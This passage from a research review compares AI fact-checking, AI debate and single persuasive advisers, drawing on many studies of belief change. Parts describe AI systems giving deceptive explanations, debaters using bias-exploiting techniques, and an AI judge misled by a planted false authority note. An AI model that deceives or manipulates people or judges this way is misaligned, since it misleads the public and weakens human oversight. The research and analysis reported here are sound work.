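|---|---|---|
| ED2D | +10.1 | +6.0 |
| Snopes | +21.9 | +19.5 |
| Both | +21.3 | +20.4 |

ED2D alone seems to help, but only about half as much as Snopes on false claims and a third as much on true ones. Even if ED2D never made a mistake, it would not close the gap completely, because the gains would be only 16.8 points on false claims and 13.8 on true ones.

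Adding ED2D to Snopes makes almost no difference. On false claims, the debate adds 2.4 points to what Snopes achieves when ED2D is right and takes away 13.2 when it is wrong. The proportion of right verdicts at which these cancel out is

$$h^*=\frac{\text{loss when wrong}}{\text{gain when right}+\text{loss when wrong}}=\frac{13.2}{2.4+13.2}\approx 0.85$$

So ED2D would have to be right about 85% of the time to be worth showing alongside Snopes on false claims, and it was right 81% of the time. On true claims, the gain when ED2D is right is 3.6 points and the loss when it is wrong is 7.2, so the threshold is 67%, which ED2D passed. Used alone, it only needs to be right slightly more than half the time (51% for false claims and 55% for true ones).

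These estimates are rough. The margin of error on ED2D's net effect is about six points either way, even if we treat all 250 answers in a group as independent, which is generous because each person gave ten of them. The gain on true claims could therefore be close to zero. The 85% threshold is even less certain because it depends on a gain of 2.4 points, or six answers out of 250.

The experiment also differs from ordinary use in ways that could matter:

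- **Unmixed verdicts:** Nobody saw ED2D be right about some claims and wrong about others. People who have seen it give several good verdicts might trust it more, and so be easier to mislead when it makes a mistake.
- **Snopes as the answer key:** Han and colleagues took the correct answers from Snopes, so a Snopes article could never be wrong. Real fact-checkers do make mistakes, although presumably far fewer than ED2D.
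- **Claims with an article:** Most false claims never get a professional fact-check. For those, the realistic alternative to ED2D is often no explanation at all, so the gains of 10 and 6 points are more relevant than the comparison with Snopes.

The harm may also depend on the subject. Han and colleagues found that debates that reached the wrong conclusion lowered readers' accuracy most on political and entertainment claims, and more on current events than on settled knowledge. This is only suggestive, because dividing such small groups by topic leaves few answers in each. If the pattern holds, ED2D's mistakes do the most harm on political news, which also has the most misinformation to correct.

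### Is this "expert-level" persuasion?

ED2D's readers improved by about three-quarters as much as Snopes readers on false claims and two-thirds as much on true ones. That is impressive for an automated system, but it falls short of the "expert-level persuasive efficacy" that Han and colleagues say ED2D has when it is right.

The statistics don't support the description either. Han and colleagues report significant differences between the conditions, all with *p* below 0.05, but do not list the comparisons. If ED2D against Snopes was one of them, Snopes was significantly more persuasive. If it wasn't, groups of 25 were too small to show that the two were equally persuasive.

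A larger experiment found a much wider gap between human and AI fact-checks. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, others saw fact-checks by a person, and a control group saw neither. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it. Discernment here is the percentage of true headlines people believed minus the percentage of false headlines they believed.

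The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5, a change small enough to be chance.

However, ChatGPT recognised only three of the 20 true headlines as true. It called four false and was unsure about the other 13, though it called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. One of the researchers wrote the human fact-checks, which were always correct, opened with a clear verdict and said whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the human fact-check data about a year after the rest. The experiment therefore compares clear, correct answers with often inconclusive ones, and tells us little about whether people trust a human more than an equally accurate AI.

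When ChatGPT labelled true headlines false, belief in them fell by 12.8 points. When it gave an unsure verdict on false headlines, belief in them rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share them by 9.8. Only two false headlines got this verdict, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, this is a reason to be careful about giving ED2D a third verdict, such as "not enough evidence". That would stop it from guessing, but some readers might take "we can't tell" as a sign that a rumour is plausible.

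In another condition, participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer, and they opened it for slightly more than half of the headlines. Belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false was 29 points higher among those who opened the fact-check than among those who did not. People may have been more likely to open it when they already believed the headline, so this doesn't mean the fact-check persuaded them that the headline was true. The result still suggests that a website like ED2D's, where people look up claims themselves, could attract many users who don't accept the answer.

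Newer AI fact-checks have done better. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tested how 1,592 Americans responded to fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answer questions on X. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. An AI product's reputation can apparently affect whether people accept a correction, even if the words are the same.

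Some readers may prefer an AI fact-checker. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) had 1,450 Republicans use a simulated social media feed where invented posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Fact-check labels from AI reduced engagement with false posts most consistently, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased.

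The effect on behaviour was small, though. Across all types of label, engagement with misleading posts fell by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%. Hegemann counted any reaction, repost or comment as engagement, including comments that disagreed with the post. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a large change in stated beliefs will produce an equally large change in behaviour.

### The test on new claims

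Three groups from the first cohort also took the unaided test on ten new claims. The table shows the percentage they judged correctly.

| New claims | Snopes group | ED2D group | No-explanation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 78.4 | 70.2 | 60.6 |
| False | 84.8 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Overall, as printed | 78.6 | 75.9 | 66.9 |

The overall figure for Snopes does not match its separate figures for true and false claims. There were five claims of each kind, so it should be the average of 78.4 and 84.8, or 81.6. This increases Snopes's lead over ED2D from 2.7 points to 5.7. Three of the figures for true and false claims (60.6, 73.2 and 70.2) also cannot be percentages of the 125 answers that 25 people would give to five claims. Some participants may have skipped questions, or there may be more misprints.

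If the rest of the table is roughly right, people who read ED2D's debates scored nine points higher than the control group. They did better on true claims as well as false ones, so the debates didn't simply make them more cynical. But the margin of error is about eight points even if we treat every answer as independent, so the true gain could be very small. Han and colleagues called the gains "significant" in the preprint and "substantial" in the published version, but reported no statistical test for this table in either.

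The gain may also have little to do with the arguments. Each reader had just seen the correct answers to 20 Snopes claims, which is decent practice at guessing Snopes's verdicts. They might have noticed that some very strange stories turn out to be true. RoBERTa's score on Snopes25 suggests that a claim's wording and subject do help predict its verdict. A group shown only the correct verdicts, without the debates, might have improved just as much.

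This group also never saw ED2D make a mistake, and Han and colleagues did not give the new claims to the cohort that saw only wrong verdicts. So we don't know whether a misleading debate makes people worse at judging the next claim.

### How much does the verdict do by itself?

No group in the ED2D experiment saw a verdict alone or an explanation from a single model, so the change in readers' answers could have come from the debate, the evidence, the verdict or some combination of these.

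The length of the debates is a reason to suspect that participants were responding to the verdict rather than the arguments. If each of the eight debaters gave just one speech of 190 words, a quarter of the permitted length, a debate would contain about 1,500 words. Reading 20 such debates at 250 words a minute would take about two hours. The paper doesn't report reading times, but many participants probably skimmed the debates or went straight to the result.

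Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, did include a group that saw verdicts without explanations. In their study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. The feedback was wrong about half the time. For 289 people, it was only a label, such as "This is TRUE". The other 300 also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

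One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said this was true and the organisation would launch a nationwide bus tour for its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign. These specific details make the explanation sound like reporting.

Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. So explanations made the AI's mistakes more persuasive, but the label accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases. If the same were true of ED2D, a one-word verdict would have produced most of the debate's effect on readers' beliefs. ED2D's explanations were much longer and came from a better model, so the proportion could easily be different.

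Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may again be because ratings had more room to get worse than to improve. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that deceptive explanations are better arguments.

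People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not noticeably better protected against deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew more about the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading one. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were somewhat less convincing when their conclusion did not follow from the reasons given. This is encouraging for debate, because an opponent's role is to point out such gaps.

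Even researchers can mix up honest and deceptive explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a longer preprint of the same work by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, also covers trivia statements. In one example, "The black box in a plane is black" is marked as true, and the correct explanation that black boxes are bright orange is marked as deceptive.

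An explanation may add very little if readers can see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open. One group saw no further explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

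Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with no explanation, giving reasons for the verdict raised the use of correct verdicts by 3 percentage points and of incorrect ones by 4, which could easily be due to chance. But only 55% to 57% of people who saw an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't see one.

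These readers were more selective than ED2D's readers, who agreed with about 81% of its correct verdicts and 53% of its incorrect ones. This may be partly because choosing "do more research" is easier than committing to the opposite answer. Warren and colleagues also gave people two short documents and up to five minutes per claim, so checking the evidence was manageable.

Explanations look riskier in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study in which people could check an AI's answer against a full document, with or without extra help. An AI-written explanation made them trust the AI more and was associated with poorer detection of its errors. Showing them the most relevant passages instead made them rely on the AI less, sometimes too little. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy.

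### Showing both sides without a verdict

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested something close to an ED2D debate without the judges. They gave 80 people claims that other volunteers had written to be hard to check. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Others saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and were not told which was right. A third group saw ten Wikipedia passages.

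One debate was about the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against the claim by citing proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had already been there. It also argued that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. A reader who sees both sides' arguments can choose between them without knowing much astronomy.

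The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation gave the correct answer.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Showing people both sides protected them from ChatGPT's mistakes but made its correct answers less useful. People who saw both sides were 21 points more accurate than those who saw a one-sided explanation when ChatGPT was wrong, and 14 points less accurate when it was right. With those differences, the one-sided explanation gives higher average accuracy if the AI is right more than 60% of the time, and ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims.

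The Wikipedia passages did about as well as the one-sided explanation overall (73% against 74%) and were much safer when ChatGPT was wrong. But people took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the explanation. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table may not be real.

ED2D also shows both sides, but its wrong debates lowered accuracy by about 17 points, close to the 14-point drop from Si and colleagues' one-sided explanations when those were wrong. Their two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 7 points. The two experiments used different models, claims and readers, but ED2D also announces a winner. The verdict may remove much of the protection that readers would otherwise get from seeing the losing side's case. Han and colleagues could test this by hiding the verdict from one group of readers and letting them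 decide for themselves, as Rahman and colleagues did with the people who followed their debates.

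## Debate compared with a single adviser

Some researchers have compared debate with a single adviser, an AI that argues unopposed for one assigned answer, to find out how much an opponent contributes. In both setups, the person hears the arguments and then decides.

The single adviser comes from AI safety research, where it represents a model that people have trained by rewarding the answers they like. Such a model might learn to argue for whatever its judges will accept, true or not. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that the adviser has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer, so a judge who always agrees with it is right no more often than one who guesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes this setup as a worst case.

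In an early test, experienced human debaters argued about a short story that the judge could see only in quoted excerpts. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser. According to slides from the *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), the debates were also 68% as long as the sessions with a single adviser. But these judges knew nothing about the story beforehand, whereas people usually come to a rumour with some opinion about it.

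### COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged a claim, spent about 11 minutes with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then judged the claim again. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The AIs cited sources, and participants could question them over three rounds. The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 adviser sessions.

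The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after each session.

| Participants | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

People were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with the single adviser. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream participants and 4.7 for sceptics, and the sceptics' gap was not statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but the single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. This difference in how the groups responded to the single adviser could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

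The sceptics were also almost as accurate as the mainstream group before they heard from any AI. A person's general view of the pandemic is apparently a poor predictor of whether they can judge a specific claim about masks. The experiment therefore provides limited evidence about correcting people who are committed to a false belief.

Debate's main advantage was that fewer people gave up correct answers. Mainstream participants went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Debate was not clearly better at correcting people who started out wrong. Among those who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, the single adviser corrected more (41.9% against 33.3%), though this difference could be due to chance.

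The debates also left people with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after single-adviser sessions. People who had heard only one side would have scored better by answering 50% every time, which gives 0.25. After debates, people did only slightly better than that, and those who were more than 80% confident were still overconfident.

### How accurate would the adviser have to be?

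The single adviser was wrong about half the time, which is too often for a fact-checking product. Rahman and colleagues report results separately by whether the adviser was right and whether it agreed with the participant's first answer. The figures below combine those sessions and do not appear in their paper.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
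| Adviser wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |

A correct adviser helped people much more than a debate did, and a wrong one did a lot of damage. If *p* is the proportion of the time that the adviser is right, it matches debate when

$$0.839\,p+0.374\,(1-p)=0.701$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.70, so an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have left people more accurate than the debates did. Comparing improvements instead of final scores, which accounts for the debate group's slightly better start, lowers the threshold to about 67%.

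ED2D judged 78% of the Snopes claims correctly. An equally accurate adviser, as persuasive as the one in this experiment, would leave people with the right answer about 74% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. Si and colleagues' experiment, which showed people either one ChatGPT explanation or two opposing ones, gave a threshold of about 60%. Both estimates suggest that, on many claims, an ordinary chatbot giving its honest best answer could leave people right more often than a debate would.

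The 70% threshold is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, even if we treat every session as independent. People would also presumably trust an adviser more once they learned it was usually right, which would make its correct answers more helpful and its mistakes more harmful.

A developer also needs to know how accurate the adviser is on the claims people will ask it about. A chatbot might be right 95% of the time about settled science and 55% of the time about yesterday's news. On these figures, the adviser would be better for the science and debate would be better for the news. Debate is also safer if the adviser's owner has a reason to mislead people, because the adviser's average accuracy on past questions would then be a poor guide to its reliability.

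In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants switched answers about 60% of the time when the adviser argued against their first answer. This points against the paper's suggestion that people often resist an adviser who disagrees with them. A correct adviser persuaded 75% of those who had started out wrong, while a wrong adviser persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. The correct answer therefore had some advantage even without an opponent to argue for it, but a wrong adviser could still mislead many people.

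### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reports a similar comparison on subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. The team analysed responses from 507 people across five conditions, and nobody judged more than one debate. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each could write up to 100 words per round for three rounds.

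In one debate, the true statement was that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s had constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had supported research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable. The truthful debater cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." That argument fails if the reader accepts that Concorde flew.

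The table compares this kind of debate with a single adviser. The numbers of people who changed their answers are calculated from the team's published percentages.

| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Gave up a right answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

As in the COVID-19 experiment, people corrected wrong answers at about the same rate in both conditions, but far fewer gave up right answers after a debate. The single adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell slightly. Confidence rose less after debates, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose.

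The size of debate's advantage is less certain. Accuracy improved by about 19 points more with debate than with the single adviser, with a rough margin of error of about 17 points. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The team says it assigned people to questions at random, but does not say it did the same for conditions. People who started with a false general belief about the subject were right 20% of the time before the debate and only 44% after it.

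Carro's team also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. For example, someone who read about the supersonic flight ban might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The second figure is not reliably better than chance, since its 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%.

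This is weak evidence of transfer, and the test was fairly easy. The team had told the debaters to argue consistently for a general position, for example that working supersonic aircraft exist. A reader who accepted that position could work out the answer about the crash. Debates about unrelated rumours would not usually give readers such a useful general fact.

Voting produced the highest accuracy. The team grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Individually, the same people had improved by only 13 points, so combining their answers seems to have increased the gain. Weighting by confidence added only two correct groups out of 72.

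Discussing the debate in groups of two to four did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. A platform that wants several readers to assess a debate would probably do better to collect their votes separately than to have them discuss it.

### Does the opponent have to reply?

In a debate, the opponent gives the judge a second case and also answers the first one. Comparing debate with a single adviser cannot show how much each of these helps the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore added a stronger comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge hears two advisers who do not respond to each other.

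In programming tests by Elasky and colleagues, a second adviser was no substitute for a critic when the judge was an AI. Adding the second adviser made no detectable difference with one pairing of models and made the judge significantly worse with another. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the two advisers did not necessarily disagree.

The best evidence about people is probably still Si and colleagues' experiment. It showed people two opposing explanations, and seeing both protected them from ChatGPT's mistakes even though neither explanation included a rebuttal of the other. Much of the protection may therefore come just from seeing that there is another side. The COVID-19 experiment would have tested this directly if it had included a group that heard two separate advisers.

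### Debaters who exploit the judge's biases

A debater might also win by framing its case to appeal to the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, both using facts from the story. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side.

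For each story, the researchers wrote an ordinary debate and then versions in which one side used one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** building the later argument around facts from the opening.
- **Verbosity:** using more words and an extra supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal-sounding language.

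Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the technique and sometimes its opponent did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right.

People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that side used one of the manipulative techniques and 50% of the time when the other side did. Half of that gap is the average shift towards the manipulating side, which was 8.6 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' statistical model (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). With such a shift, about 59% of judges would choose the manipulating side in an otherwise even debate. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

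Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulations that had already worked on an AI, not the average attempt, though a real manipulator could select arguments in the same way.

Second, the researchers rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. This makes the comparison clean, but it removes one of debate's main defences. The experiment also had no single-adviser group, so it cannot show whether having an opponent made the techniques less effective.

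Liu and colleagues also report a strong advantage for the first speaker. In debates without manipulation, people were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so people may have done worse on the second pair because those stories were harder.

### What protected some judges

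After choosing a side, participants said whether either side had seemed biased. About 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or they may have called the side biased because they had already rejected it.

Noticing the manipulation did not make people more accurate. Those who identified the manipulating side were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. This makes sense because the truthful side was the manipulator about half the time, so a reader who distrusts everyone who uses jargon will reject some true claims. People were also poor at detecting whether a debate was manipulated, with 55% reporting bias in manipulated debates and 49% in ordinary ones.

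Experience did not reliably protect people either. People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate, and neither were those who knew about the particular bias. Those who said they were very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who were not (42% against 58%).

Attention to physical evidence looks more promising. Among people who explained their choice, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In a story about a stolen necklace, the important clue was the marks a guest's pointed heels had left in the carpet. People who used physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases. The others, several of whom suspected a colonel because his suit had large pockets, were right in only 4 of 16.

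But the physical clues were much more useful in some stories than others. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on them did slightly worse than those who didn't, and were just as likely to side with the manipulator. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, but did not test one.

### AI models as judges

Researchers have also run these comparisons with AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the personas of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as people (70.1%).

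Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that persona judges could supervise other AI systems. That may be so, but the persona judges were about eight points more accurate than the people they imitated, so using them to predict how well the public would judge the debates would have given too optimistic an estimate.

Carro's team got much less encouraging results. The table shows how accurate several models were before and after reading the debates. The models had no instructions about what to believe.

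| AI judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma, a small open model, got much worse. Most of these models already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. Models that judge a fact-checking debate are in the same position when the claim is about something they learned in training. This is another reason to check whether a model does better without a debate before adding one.

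Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three, and requiring three copies to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped panels of seven only when they included different models and personas. ED2D's five scoring judges do not have to agree, but they are all GPT-4o, so they may well make the same mistakes.

An AI judge with tools to check the evidence can still be misled. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could investigate another agent's work. They added a false note, supposedly from an authority, reporting the result of an earlier check. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence.

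### Testing persuasion on simulated people

Data from Carro's team show that testing a debate on AI models instead of people can give a badly misleading result. The team told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the subject, and compared the effects of debate and a single adviser. The table shows the model's accuracy alongside that of people who really held such a belief.

| Judges with a false general belief | Debate | Single adviser |
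|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

In both columns, the results for people moved in the opposite direction from Claude's, so a developer who tested only on Claude would conclude that misinformed people need a single adviser and that debate makes them less accurate. The human groups were small (45 and 32 people), and neither change was statistically significant by itself, so the true difference could be smaller. The results also depend on the choice of model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same kind of instruction, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

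The instructions may be part of the problem. The team told the models to answer from their assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that keeps its false belief may be following the first instruction rather than judging the arguments to be weak.

The same difficulty appears with ordinary online arguments. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and asked eight models to respond to each reply as the poster would.

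The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Half of the replies had changed the writer's mind, so chance agreement is 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with people about 58.9% of the time, so its κ was (0.589 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.178, where 1 is perfect agreement. But writers may not have read every reply or marked every change of mind, so even a model that imitated people perfectly might score well below 1.

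The models also responded to different features of the replies than people did. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that introduced new material and sounded certain. The models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, and gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. Testing several models would not average out these differences, because the models' responses were much more similar to one another than to people's.

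Simulations do better when they start from a real person's opinion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on three topics, including universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. They then gave six models each person's demographic details, personality traits and starting opinion, and asked the models to predict that person's opinion after reading the comments.

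Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias towards agreeing or disagreeing. This is only a modest success, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in such a test. On a five-point scale, the models' predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also could not predict which comments people would find convincing, which is a serious problem for a developer trying to choose between two versions of a debate.

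When the models also had to predict people's starting opinions, their predictions failed altogether, and demographic details did not consistently help. A developer would therefore have to ask real people what they believe before simulating how a debate would change their minds. The developer could then show those same people the debate for little extra cost.

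## When one AI argues for or against a false belief

Far more people have taken part in experiments with a single persuasive AI than in experiments on AI debate. The single AI has no opponent, so these experiments can't measure what an opponent adds. But they provide the best evidence on whether factual argument changes people's minds at all. If it doesn't, people can get little more from a debate than a verdict.

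### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as a desire for certainty or control, which implies that facts should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know a great deal of supposed evidence for their theory, and a language model can respond to whatever evidence a particular person brings up.

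Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then spent three rounds trying to persuade some participants that their theory was false, and talked to a control group about something unrelated. The conversations took about eight minutes, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

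Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second, a drop of about 20% from the starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters of the treatment group still did not reject their theory. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview.

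Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants about their theory again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. Even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker evaluated claims the model made and rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

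These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. The accompanying summary still reports a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, although the exact effects may differ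 slightly from those above.

### Election denial and antisemitism

Later experiments tested the method on beliefs closer to people's political and religious identities. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. An AI responded to the specific claim each person made, tailoring its case either to their information or to their values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim, and neither was clearly better. The strongest election deniers changed their minds most, though they also had the most room to change.

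In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study supported by the ADL (an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism), Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced that belief. It also made participants who had started out unfavourable towards Jews more favourable.

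Both studies included a condition that Han and colleagues left out of their test of ED2D, in which people received something close to a verdict without any arguments. Hopkins and colleagues told some people only that their claim was incorrect. Rabb and colleagues told some that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, and gave no counterarguments. The full conversation worked better in both studies. It also took more time and attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the facts, but it is evidence against the idea that people only respond to the label.

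### What does the persuading

Two studies suggest that the AI's persuasiveness doesn't depend on people deferring to machines as knowledgeable or neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still worked when people perceived the AI as human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that the chatbots worked despite people perceiving them as AI, not because of it.

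*Just the facts* compared eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Rabb and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the factual content of the model's replies accounted for most of the effect.

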